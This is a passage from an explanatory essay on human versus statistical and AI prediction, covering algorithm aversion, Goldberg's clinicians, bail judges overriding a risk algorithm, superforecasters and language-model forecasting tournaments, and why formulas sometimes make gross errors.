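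Making many guesses is useful if someone can check them easily, as when a search team can look for a lost boat in several places. Even then, noise is a poor way to generate the guesses. Someone who placed 29 guesses $2,000 apart, centred on the model's prediction, would have one within $1,000 of the price in 99.6% of sales.

### Why people value the rare hit

Hillel Einhorn, who ran the Hodgkin's disease study, offered an explanation in his 1986 article *Accepting Error to Make Less Error*. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), he thought people believe that algorithms are bound to err but that humans can be perfect. Relying on a human then seems to be the only chance of avoiding error.

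Einhorn's "Accepting Error to Make Less Error" describes what a good statistical rule does. Suppose a light is red on 70% of trials and green on 30%, in random order. Someone who always guesses red accepts being wrong about every green and is right 70% of the time. Someone who tries to catch the greens by guessing green at random on 30% of trials is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), because they correctly call green on 9% of all trials but miss a red on 21%.

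*People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* (Dietvorst and Bharti, 2020) proposes that people have *diminishing sensitivity to error*, so the difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between being off by 10 and by 12. In nine studies with 4,820 participants, people chose between forecasting methods according to how likely they thought each was to produce a near-perfect answer. When two methods were otherwise equally good, they preferred the one whose performance varied more.

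This can make people reject the best possible algorithm. In experiments that Chicago Booth describes, participants chose between their own predictions and an algorithm that always followed the best strategy. As the researchers made the task more uncertain, perfect forecasts became less likely for the algorithm and for anyone else, but participants became more likely to choose their own predictions. They did so even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average, because they thought they had a better chance of being exactly right. That belief would have been wrong for the participants who predicted the percentiles of business students, since the model came close more often than they did.

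Dietvorst's 2025 paper reports 16 further studies. In one, participants learned how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, then predicted the number for the next flower. The petal counts had the same mean, median and mode as the random number generator. About 68% of participants gave a number within half a petal of 5, the mode. In two other studies, participants who did better on a short test of numerical skill were more likely to predict a mode, so the choice doesn't seem to come from confusion about numbers.

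In another study, people rated how happy they would be with predictions that missed by different amounts. On a nine-point scale, happiness fell by 2.3 points between a perfect prediction and one that was off by 1, and by less than 1 point for each further unit. For bets on a die roll, the first drop was 5.25 points and later drops were at most 0.2, presumably because most people think of such a bet as either right or wrong.

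Dietvorst then asked people to choose between two models. One was exactly right in eight trials out of nine and off by 9 in the other. The second was off by 1 in eight trials and by 8 in the other, which gave it a smaller squared error. He set the bonuses so that both models would pay the same on average, and 87% of participants chose the one that was usually right. In another study he paid people according to squared error, so the model with more exact predictions earned them an average of $1.01 per prediction instead of $1.07. Again, 87% chose it.

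Most people want predictions to be nearly right as often as possible, but they still care how large the other errors are. In one choice, 92% of people preferred a model that was always off by 1 to a model that was perfect in two trials out of ten but off by 4 or 8 in the others, although both had the same expected bonus.

These results suggest that few people would knowingly choose Beth over the model. For illustration, Dietvorst represents diminishing sensitivity by raising the error to a power between 0 and 1, with lower powers for people who care less about the size of a large error. If errors follow a bell curve, the average penalty is proportional to their standard deviation raised to the same power. With a power of 0.5, the model's penalty is proportional to 3.2 and Beth's to 3.9. With a power of 0.1, they are proportional to 1.26 and 1.30, and the model has the lower penalty at every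 power above zero. Someone would prefer Beth only if they cared about little except whether a prediction was within $1,000.

The same preference affects whether people use a model at all. In the number-machine experiment, participants could rely on their own predictions, which were off by 1.8 on average, or on a model's, which were off by 1.0. When the model was always off by 1, 36% of participants used it, compared with 51% when it was exactly right half the time and off by 2 the rest. Dietvorst got more people to use the model by adding random noise to it, and they earned more as a result.

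He suggests several reasons for diminishing sensitivity. People may remember predictions only as right, close or wrong. They may want to show that they have mastered a subject, which an almost-right answer does not do. Many of the rewards they know go only to the best performer. When asked for a prediction, they may also assume the point is to be right.

### Algorithm aversion

Diminishing sensitivity is one reason people turn down better forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey identified another, which they called *algorithm aversion*. In their five studies, participants chose whether to tie a bonus to a model's forecasts or to a person's, usually their own. Some had first watched the model make forecasts, some had made their own, and others had done both or neither. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it.

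The 741 participants who saw both the model and the person make forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. Seeing the model's mistakes lowered their confidence in it, but seeing the person's larger mistakes mostly did not lower their confidence in the person. When participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, people's errors were nearly twice the model's.

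The 2015 paper is about what happens after people see an algorithm err, but others have cited it as evidence about how often people use algorithms in general, as Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation*. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies, in which people preferred AI when they thought it more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. They were wary of it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) pooled results from 76,142 participants over two decades and found a mild aversion on average, which had shrunk almost to nothing in the most recent years. Even if people become more willing to use algorithms in general, they may still drop one after seeing it make a mistake, or prefer a method that sometimes gets things exactly right.

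### When a near-perfect answer is worth chasing

Sometimes only an exact answer counts, as in a competition to guess the number of sweets in a jar. It then makes sense to want near-perfect answers, but the way to get them is to predict the most likely outcome, which a formula can do. For the spotted petals, the formula should predict 5 instead of 3.2.

Competition can reward people simply for guessing differently from their rivals. Suppose ten players bet on the red and green light, and those who are right share a prize on every trial. If all ten bet on red, each can expect 7% of a prize per trial (0.7 ÷ 10). A player who switches to green can expect 30%, because nobody else claims a share on green trials. When seven bet on red and three on green, each expects 10% and has no reason to switch. Schulze, van Ravenzwaaij and Newell (2015), in *Of matchers and maximizers*, showed that guessing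 in proportion to the odds can be the best strategy under competition, and that people learned to do it when it was. Investors and publishers who compete for the same few successes may likewise do better with a guess their rivals have not made. They can differ from their rivals without being inconsistent themselves.

Bold judges usually have no advantage in finding a rare winner. Suppose an employer wants one star from 100 applicants and hires the person with the highest predicted performance. If predictions and performance both follow bell curves, the number of standard deviations by which the person hired outperforms the typical applicant will on average be about 2.5 times the validity of the predictions. With the average validities that Kuncel and colleagues found for job performance, 0.44 for formulas and 0.28 for experts, that is 1.1 standard deviations for the formula's choice and 0.7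 for the expert's. An employer who wants stars would do better with a more varied pool of applicants, because the gain grows in proportion to the spread in their performance. Adding noise to the predictions only makes the employer more likely to pick the wrong person.

Aiming for perfect answers is a mistake when larger errors do more harm and an exact answer brings no extra benefit. Chicago Booth gives the example of a manager who rejects a better sales forecast, hoping that a human will predict next quarter's demand exactly, and then pays for unnecessary stock. It also says some people might put off using self-driving cars because they think a human driver is more likely to make the perfect decision, even if the cars would greatly improve safety on average. Avoiding a fatal crash matters far more than making a perfect journey instead of an ordinary safe one.

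In another of Dietvorst's studies, described by Chicago Booth, participants who learned that an algorithm usually missed their performance goal kept to their own forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst thinks people treat human judgement as the default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough to replace it, when they should ask which of the two is better. He also suspects, but has not tested, that the number of predictions matters. The designer of a model thinks about thousands of forecasts, while someone who uses it once may only want it to be right this time.

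## Are the best human judges better than the model, and can they be found in advance?

The average person predicts less accurately than a formula on most tasks. If a few of a hospital's clinicians reliably beat the formula, the hospital could send them the difficult cases, but it would first have to identify them. This is hard because a record of past predictions reflects both skill and luck.

Suppose 29 clinicians are equally good, each with a true validity of 0.30, and a hospital scores each of them on 50 patients. On average, luck will give the top clinician a validity of about 0.54 and the bottom one a validity close to zero. The top clinician will probably fall back to about 0.30 on the next 50 patients, which will disappoint a manager who promoted them based on the first result. With 861 patients each, luck matters much less, and the top clinician would show about 0.36 and the bottom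 one about 0.24.

### Real differences between clinicians

The 29 clinicians in Goldberg's study each rated 861 patients, and their validities ranged from 0.14 to 0.39. The standard deviation of these validities was 0.065, about twice the roughly 0.03 that luck alone would produce. Because independent variances add, about three-quarters of the variance must have come from real differences in skill. The true share may be higher, since all 29 rated the same patients and an unusually easy group would have raised everyone's validity together.

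Even so, the best clinician's validity of 0.39 was below the formula's 0.44 and the 0.43 of the best of the 29 models of clinicians. The 0.39 probably includes some luck. If we move it a quarter of the way towards the average of 0.28, the best guess for this clinician's validity on new patients is about 0.36. The best model copied the third-ranked clinician, who had a better policy than the top clinician despite giving less accurate ratings.

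A hospital would rarely have 861 diagnosed patients for each clinician. If clinicians differ in skill as much as these did, skill accounts for about one-sixth of the variance in their scores on 50 patients and the rest is luck, so a clinician who scored 0.54 should expect about 0.32 on the next 50. Skill accounts for half of the variance at roughly 260 patients. The seven settings in the study had between 42 and 200 patients each, so it isn't surprising that the top clinician changed from one setting to the next.

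Where nobody knows the outcomes, the hospital would need some other sign of skill. Goldberg tried consistency, the *R*ₛ of the lens model equation, but it had no relationship to accuracy. He also tried agreement with the average rating of all 29 clinicians. Models of the clinicians who agreed most with the group did about as well as the group. Models of those who agreed less did either much better or much worse, and nothing showed in advance which. He therefore suggested that anyone modelling a single clinician should choose the one closest to the group average. Only four of the 29 clinicians were more accurate than the averaged ratings, so a hospital that pooled everyone's ratings would have done nearly as well as one that knew who its best clinicians were.

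### Dawes's reply about outstanding judges

Critics of these studies often said that averages hide a few really outstanding judges. Dawes answered in 1979 by counting them in three studies:

- Among the 29 clinicians, five beat a formula with equal weights and none beat the fitted weights.
- Among the 80 Illinois students who predicted other students' grades, none beat equal weights. The same was true of the students who did the task in Oregon.
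- Among Libby's 43 loan officers, nine were better at picking out future bankruptcies than the ratio of assets to liabilities, and three did equally well.

The loan officers are the critics' strongest evidence, since a fifth of them beat the ratio. But each officer judged only 60 firms, and a few would have beaten the ratio by luck even if all 43 had been equally good.

A university vice-president told Dawes that his research only proved he had used poor judges, and that the university could find better ones. Dawes called this an argument from a vacuum, because critics had had 25 years since Meehl's book to produce better judges and had not done so.

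This is a fair reply to the claim that some people are exceptionally good at combining facts, but it doesn't cover judges who have information the formula lacks. The clinicians, students and loan officers saw only the cues the formula used, so none of them could have noticed a "broken leg", a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. To find out whether some judges make good use of private information, researchers have to study people who meet the person they are judging.

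### Bail judges who beat an algorithm

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm there uses recorded facts to score each defendant's risk of "pretrial misconduct", which means failing to appear in court or getting arrested for a new crime before trial, and then recommends release or detention. The judges often departed from the recommendation, which is called an *override*, for defendants with low scores as well as those with high ones.

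Directly comparing misconduct rates among the defendants each judge released would be unfair. A bail judge who releases 90% of defendants will see more missed hearings than one who releases 50%, even if both are equally good at recognising risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 700 of 1,000 defendants, they compared the misconduct rate in that group with the rate among the 700 defendants with the lowest risk scores. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking will do exactly as well as the algorithm, however many people she releases. A judge who departs from the ranking for particular defendants will do better or worse depending on whether she predicts misconduct more accurately than the algorithm.

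The algorithm's 700 will include some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done if released. The researchers could still estimate the algorithm's results because the court assigned defendants to judges almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix. Suppose that among the 700 defendants with the lowest scores, a strict judge releases 80%, of whom 10% get into trouble, and a lenient judge releases 90%, of whom 11% do. Extending this trend to a judge who releases all of them gives 12%, which is the estimate for the algorithm. The actual analysis used all the judges and many different score cutoffs. The results were similar when the researchers fitted the trend in other ways, and when they extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and calculated bounds for the remaining defendants.

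On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points, a 15% increase. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10% of judges did better, and the paper reports that their decisions were fairer as well as more accurate. Nearly 70% of all judges made overrides that were no better than random ones. Angelova and colleagues allowed for sampling error when they calculated these shares, so luck alone does not explain the 10% who beat the algorithm. The results also held when they counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent crimes.

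The researchers then did for bail judges what Goldberg had done for clinicians, building an algorithm that predicted the judges' own release decisions from the recorded facts and comparing it with the judges. The best judges clearly outperformed the model of their own decisions, while the rest clearly did worse than theirs. In terms of the lens model equation, only the best judges' departures from their usual policy reflected enough knowledge to outweigh the noise.

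### What set the best bail judges apart

The two groups used the recorded facts in much the same way, overriding the algorithm about equally often, for similar defendants and at similar risk scores. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have, though Angelova and colleagues call their evidence for this suggestive.

The less accurate judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an address in another state, and too little to facts that predict a lot, such as an aggravating risk factor. They also set money bail more often and did worse with the defendants released on it, perhaps because risky defendants who can pay go free while safe ones who can't stay in jail. The best judges were much more likely to release defendants on other conditions, such as drug treatment or mental health counselling.

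The less accurate judges also overreacted to dramatic events. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to jail the low-risk defendants who came next. The additional jailing had no detectable effect on misconduct rates. This is an example of occasion noise, since the earlier case gives almost no information about the next defendant.

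In a survey, the best judges and the less accurate ones reported using the recorded facts similarly when they decided whether to set money bail. But the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race, while the best judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and how much money the defendant had.

Some of the best judges' advantage may come from influencing outcomes rather than predicting them. A defendant whose judge orders drug treatment may turn up for court because of the treatment. Dawes gives a less helpful example of this effect, in which a waiter who decides that certain customers are poor tippers serves them less attentively, gets a small tip and concludes that he was right. A court that wants less misconduct benefits whether a judge foresees trouble or prevents it. But preventing trouble doesn't show that a judge predicts better than any model,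 and a court could use an algorithm to decide whom to release and still order the treatment.

A court could not have picked out the best judges from their biographies. They had about the same demographics, political affiliations and years of experience as the other judges, and they were spread evenly from strict to lenient. The one notable difference was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. That is a weak basis for choosing judges, because many of the less accurate ones presumably had not worked in it either.

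The court would have to rely on records, which must be long to be useful. Suppose the algorithm's misconduct rate is 13.6% and a judge's is 16%, which is the average gap the researchers found. The court would need outcomes for roughly 900 people the judge released for that gap to be twice its standard error. Busy bail judges may reach that number, but the psychologists who assessed managers in Yu and Kuncel's data had each seen about 11 candidates.

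### Forecasters who stay accurate

Track records are much easier to interpret in forecasting tournaments. All entrants give probabilities for the same events, such as elections or changes in interest rates, and the organisers score them once the outcomes are known. Unlike a bail judge's decision, a forecast doesn't affect which outcomes can be observed.

In the best-known tournament, which the American government funded from 2011, the most accurate participants became known as *superforecasters*. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and her colleagues reported in 2015 that superforecasters, whom the organisers picked out after each year's results, stayed accurate in the following years. If they had merely been lucky, they would have slipped back towards the average. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, Mellers and colleagues found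 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead.

Not all of this was individual talent, because the organisers also put the superforecasters in teams. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, cites randomised trials from the tournament in which teams consistently did better than individuals. But the tournament shows that an organisation can identify very good human judges in advance by asking many people the same questions and scoring their answers.

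Their skill has more to do with consistency than with insight. Angelova and colleagues compare their best bail judges to these forecasters, who were better than typical participants at separating signal from noise. They also cite a 2021 study by Satopää and others, which found that the methods that improved forecasts in the tournament worked mainly by reducing noise, and much less by adding information or removing bias.

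This is hard to reconcile with the view that people reach their best judgements because they are less consistent than a formula. That view implies an erratic judge with rare triumphs and frequent failures, but superforecasters have neither to an unusual degree. They do well over hundreds of questions because their probabilities don't vary without reason.

Good Judgment reports that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards the view that the Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Its superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts, because the Federal Reserve had given no sign of changing course, and they were right. The company chose this example to advertise its forecasters, but it matches the bail study, in which the less accurate judges changed their behaviour after a shocking case that had no bearing on the next one.

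### Language models against the best forecasters

A formula needs many similar past cases, so for a long time nobody could build one for questions like whether two countries will sign a treaty by June. Language models can attempt such questions because they read the news and reason about it in words. They were clearly worse than the best human forecasters in 2024 and 2025, but the gap almost closed during 2026.

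The most careful comparison comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which has ten of its top forecasters, called Pros, answer some of the same questions as AI systems, called bots. The Pros' forecasts stay hidden so that the bots can't copy them, and nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are due. Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and the ten best bots into another, then scores the teams against each other. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the full series of scores.

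| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the first four seasons but in neither season of 2026, and the summer gap is tiny compared with the variation from question to question. Individual Pros are still strong. In the spring, nine of the ten beat all 173 bots on the shared questions. In the summer, four of the ten beat every bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Metaculus points out that rankings of individuals are less reliable than the team scores, because luck is more likely to put someone in the wrong place when there are many competitors.

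In the spring results, the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins, so the average scores were almost level. The bots did worse on yes-or-no questions and better on numerical ones, though only 21 questions were numerical. These results bear on the old view of people and models, but one season of 99 questions isn't enough to show a stable difference between the two.

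Metaculus also picked its ten best bots in advance, using about 200 questions that the Pros did not answer, and then tested them on the questions that both had answered. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. Pooling everyone worked well for Goldberg's clinicians, who were all trained for the task, but it works badly when many of the entrants perform poorly.

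A second comparison, ForecastBench, uses questions from prediction markets and automatically generated questions about data such as share prices. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the firm Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on the newer questions.

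Good Judgment objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, which is not how they normally work, and that on market questions an AI system may just repeat the market price. Forecasts from one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been given. The pseudonymous Dominus (2026) checked this for the whole leaderboard in *The copier line*. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August, 442 did worse on market questions than the price they were given. None did better once the analysis allowed for the fact that, among 527 forecasters, some will look good by luck. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. If anything, this strengthens the case that the two are roughly equal, but neither has been shown to add information beyond the market price.

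Good Judgment also pointed out that the Pros had beaten the bots by a large margin at Metaculus. That margin disappeared in the 2026 seasons. Earlier claims that AI matched the best forecasters deserved doubt, because most of them relied on testing models on questions that had already been settled. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence up to May, explains that a model's search tools can turn up pages that reveal the answers to such questions. The Metaculus seasons don't have this problem.

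On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, in a field of hundreds. Other AI systems came second and fifth. Hindustan Times reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and about $2,000 on it. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and because the contest covers only four months, it does not test forecasts over several years.

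People may still do better than AI systems on other kinds of questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute thought that AI systems were still worse than top superforecasters at these, but were waiting for a proper test.

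Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI firm Preseen, writes in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that he used to think people would keep an advantage because they have a feel for how things usually go. He now thinks human forecasters often use this feel as a substitute for analysis that would take too long. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic documents published by Ethiopia's election board. A human forecaster could have found the same documents, so the information was private only in the sense that nobody else had bothered to look.

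These systems also differ from the formulas in the older debate because the same language model can give different probabilities when asked the same question twice. Their builders deal with this noise by averaging, as Goldberg did with his clinicians' judgements. In the autumn 2025 tournament, 86% of the prize-winning developers who answered a survey combined several forecasts for each question, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*.

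### Contests with an answer to find

Models can sometimes match or beat the best human performance. At the 2025 final of the ICPC, the leading programming contest for universities, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, according to The Decoder. In July 2026, the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the news agency AFP reported. Only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved a perfect score.

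AI systems now do well on research problems too. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished mathematics, gave five systems 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. Thirty experts graded the answers without knowing which system had written them. The best system solved nine of the problems, and at least one other system solved the tenth.

These tasks differ from predictions because a perfect score is possible. The statement of a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the term for unpredictable variance in the error equation is zero, and a better reasoner can keep improving until he or she gets every answer right. The file on a bail defendant doesn't settle whether he will come to court, so even the best forecaster can only estimate the rate among people with the same file. Someone who says "he will definitely come" will often be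 right without having any special insight.

When answers can be checked, trying many different ones is useful, as in the search for a lost boat. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its attempts are independent, and a reliable checker recognises a correct solution. With 29 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁹, or about 95%. This works because the attempts vary, and a system that repeated the same wrong proof 29 times would gain nothing. A person with one brilliant idea and 28 bad ones can succeed in the same way, because checking will identify the brilliant one.

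Checking takes effort even in mathematics. The thirty experts met for two days to grade the solutions, and First Proof deducted points for wrong answers to discourage systems from answering when unsure. But mathematicians can check an answer before anyone has to rely on it. If 29 bail judges give 29 opinions about one defendant, the court has to act on one of them, or on their average, before the hearing date, when it finds out which was right.

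How much the best human and AI forecasters can still improve depends on how predictable the future is. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports results and 6% on cinema takings. Daniel Reeves, a co-author of the study, thinks this may be close to the limit. The post argues that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, so even a large gain in skill looks small there. The market's gain over the simple sports model was half as large as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. The post puts the odds at 70 to 30 that AI systems will go far beyond the best human forecasters. If Reeves is right, they will level off near where superforecasters already are, and no method will do much better.

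## Do models avoid gross errors?

People who think the best human judgements surpass any model usually think that a model avoids big mistakes because it is consistent. Whether it does depends on what counts as a big mistake. Some errors are numerically large, like predicting a two-day hospital stay for a patient who stays for 30. Others are obvious, because anyone who looked at the case would object. A formula that predicts 2.4 children for every couple is always obviously wrong, but seldom by much. An investor who turns down a start-up that later earns billions makes an enormous error, but one that nobody could have pointed out at the time. Meehl's cinema equation gives a man in a hip cast a high chance of going out on Friday, which is both a large error and an obvious one.

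### A hospital drops Goldberg's formula

Dawes reports that the Veterans Administration hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, stopped using Goldberg's formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because it made "obvious errors". Dawes does not describe the errors, but a patient might, for example, tell a nurse that voices are giving him orders and then answer the questionnaire so guardedly that the formula classes him as neurotic.

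A rough calculation shows how much accuracy the hospital may have lost. Suppose it has 100 patients, half of them psychotic, and the staff and the formula each diagnose half of the patients as psychotic. The share of correct diagnoses is then (1 + validity)/2. Validity in Goldberg's study was 0.44 for the formula and 0.28 for the typical clinician, so the formula gets 72 patients right and the clinician 64. Suppose also that six of the formula's 28 mistakes are glaring. The staff will spot those six at once, but their own 36 mistakes will look like reasonable diagnoses of difficult patients. If they drop the formula because of the six, they will make eight more mistakes per 100 patients.

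The hospital may still have been right. Six patients in obvious danger could matter more than 36 borderline ones, and a count of mistakes doesn't reflect this. When Remus and Jenicke raised a similar objection, Dawes replied that they never said how serious the different mistakes were. The hospital could have worked this out by listing the obvious errors and the consequences each would have had.

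Dawes thinks people also compare formulas unfairly with human judges. They remember the exceptions to a formula, such as someone with an IQ of "only 130" who earned an advanced degree, and forget the cases it got right. A formula also comes with a figure for how poorly it predicts. A dean once dismissed a graduate admissions formula with a validity of 0.4, compared with 0.2 for the admissions committee, by writing that "Twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that the formula accounted for 16% of the variation in students' later ratings and the committee for 4%, and that nobody had shown the other 84% to be predictable. Like Meehl, he wanted clinicians to keep records of their predictions.

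### What keeps a formula's errors small

Suppose a college's students average 3.0 in their first year, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Their school grades averaged 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and have a validity of 0.5 for predicting first-year grades. The weight with the smallest squared error is the validity times the ratio of the two standard deviations, or 0.5 × 0.4/0.5 = 0.4. The formula is therefore:

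predicted grade = 3.0 + 0.4 × (school grade − 3.4)

If applicants' school grades run from 2.0 to 4.0, the predictions can only run from about 2.4 to 3.2. The cue has a limited range, and its weight pulls every prediction towards the average, more strongly when the cue is weaker. Here, an applicant one standard deviation above average at school gets a prediction only half a standard deviation above average.

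For a student who goes on to earn 3.2, this formula cannot be wrong by more than 0.8. An interviewer who dislikes the same student might predict 1.0 and be wrong by 2.2. The formula makes its largest errors on unusual students, such as one who falls ill and finishes with 0.5, a result few interviewers would have foreseen either.

The protection disappears if the input is wrong. If a clerk types 37 instead of 3.7, the formula predicts a first-year grade of 16.4 on a scale that stops at 4. An interviewer reading the same form would assume that someone had left out the decimal point. A programmer can prevent this mistake by making the program reject any grade above 4.0. A 2.9 that should have been 3.9 is harder to catch because it looks normal, and it lowers the prediction by 0.4.

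A formula can also go badly wrong on cases unlike those used to build it. Children grow by roughly 6 cm a year between the ages of 4 and 12, so a formula that starts at 102 cm for a four-year-old and adds 6 cm a year will usually be only a few centimetres out. For a 30-year-old, it gives 258 cm. Anyone can see that this is wrong, but the calculation doesn't show where the formula stops working.

A model can also make gross errors because its target was badly chosen, even if it predicts that target well. Suppose a hospital wants to offer extra care to its sickest patients and trains a model to predict each patient's medical bills, which are easier to record than sickness. People who can't afford treatment have low bills however ill they are, so even a model that predicts bills very accurately will rank a very sick, poor patient below a healthier, rich one. Checking its predictions against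 actual bills will not reveal the mistake.

### Calculation and intuition go wrong differently

Formulas look safe in the college example because a computer does the arithmetic. Older studies in which people did the calculating found almost the reverse of the usual view. Calculation produced both the exact answers and the wildly wrong ones, while intuitive answers were seldom exact but seldom far off.

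The psychologist Egon Brunswik, whose lens model led to the lens model equation, gave students two versions of one problem (Brunswik, 1956). In the first, 28 students judged an object's real size by eye, with the normal clues to its distance. In the second, 27 students answered an exam question that gave the numbers they needed to calculate the size. Some students took part in both. The correct answer was 8 cm. An answer of 16 cm would have been correct if the question had asked how large the object would look in a picture.

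Judgements by eye clustered around an average of 8.95 cm, with no peak at exactly 8. Among the students who calculated, 13 of 27 gave exactly 8 cm. A smaller group gave 16 cm, the correct answer to a different question, and some were much further out, the worst by a factor of about a thousand. On a logarithmic scale, Brunswik found that the spread of answers was more than ten times as wide for calculation as for judgement by eye. In an earlier survey of size judgements in everyday settings, the worst errors by eye were only three- or fourfold.

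Brunswik thought this was because the eye uses many overlapping clues to distance. None is fully reliable, but if one is misleading, the others limit the error. A calculation depends on a few exact numbers and a sequence of steps, so nothing compensates for a wrong step. He compared calculation to trains at a junction, which can run with precision to the wrong destination.

Brunswik also warned that his two tasks might not be typical, and he published little about the experiment beyond a graph and a short account. Athy, Friedrich and Delany (2008), in *Replication and Pedagogy in the History of Psychology VI*, repeated and extended the experiment. They too found that reasoning led to fewer but more extreme errors than perception, although a modern statistical analysis led to different conclusions from Brunswik's reading of his graph.

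Which pattern is better depends on how much large errors matter. Most of Dietvorst's participants chose a model that was usually exact over one with a smaller squared error, so they would presumably prefer to calculate. Someone more worried about large errors may prefer to judge by eye, at least if nobody is going to check the calculations.

### The highway engineers

Hammond, Hamm and colleagues tested the idea in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984), later published in a journal as *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (1987). Twenty-one highway engineers each spent about 20 hours on the study. They judged 40 stretches of rural road in Colorado for beauty, safety and traffic capacity, first from film strips, then from bar graphs of each road's features, and finally by writing their own formulas with a calculator. The researchers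 compared the results with 91 citizens' ratings for beauty, seven years of accident records for safety, and the standard engineering manual for capacity.

The formulas gave both the best and the worst results. One engineer first gave ten features of a road's safety equal weights of 0.10, then raised the important ones to 0.12 and meant to lower the others to 0.08. He wrote 0.8 instead, so the least important features counted the most. His formula's predictions correlated 0.07 with the accident rates and were off by 44 on average, on a scale he had intended to run from 0 to 32. Another engineer put an extra minus sign in his capacity formula, and its answers correlated −0.57 with the true capacities. When the researchers corrected this and a smaller slip, the correlation rose to 0.88, which moved him from last place to first.

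The mistakes were more serious in some tasks than in others. Eight engineers made mistakes in their beauty formulas, but the typical faulty formula gave almost the same answers as the corrected one, with a correlation of 0.997. The correlation was 0.72 for safety and 0.67 for capacity. Most of the beauty formulas were plain weighted sums, in which a somewhat wrong weight does little harm, as Dawes had found. Capacity depends on a chain of multiplications and tables, so a mistake at one step carries through to the end.

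Hammond and colleagues stress that the formulas were not always the most accurate method. For capacity, 11 of 20 engineers did better with the film strips or the bar graphs than with their own formula, as did 11 of 21 for safety and 3 of 21 for beauty. But this comparison sets the formula against the better of two other methods. If all three were equally good, the formula would come first for only about a third of the engineers. It came first for nearly half of them on capacity and safety, and for 18 of 21 on beauty. When the researchers removed the slips from the formulas and the inconsistency from the other judgements, the formula came first for 8 of 20, 9 of 21 and 7 of 21 engineers, which is close to a third each time. The engineers' knowledge was about equally good whichever method they used, and the formulas' advantage came from applying it consistently.

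The study does not test the outcome-trained models that courts and banks use, since nobody fitted the engineers' formulas to accident records. It does show how a gross error can enter. A computer will not make occasional slips in applying a formula, but if a programmer types 0.8 for 0.08, it will apply the wrong weight to every road in the state. Fitting the weights to data and testing them on new cases is likely to catch such a mistake, but an untested equal-weight rule lacks that safeguard.

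### The same mistake everywhere

Replacing many judges with one model turns separate errors into shared ones. Suppose 100 hospitals each need to predict how many beds they will need this winter. The local managers' errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 20 beds. A single model's error has a standard deviation of only 10 beds, but it is the same for every hospital.

The model gives every hospital a better forecast. But if patients can move between hospitals, the total is what matters. The managers' errors partly cancel, so the error in their total has a standard deviation of 20 × √100 = 200 beds. The model's errors add up to 10 × 100 = 1,000 beds, five times as many.

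The model's total loses its advantage over the managers' when its errors at any two hospitals have a correlation of 0.03, and above that the managers' total is more accurate. This assumes that the managers' errors are independent, which is unlikely because they read the same news and learned the same methods. If their errors had a correlation of 0.24 between hospitals, their total would be no better than that of the fully shared model.

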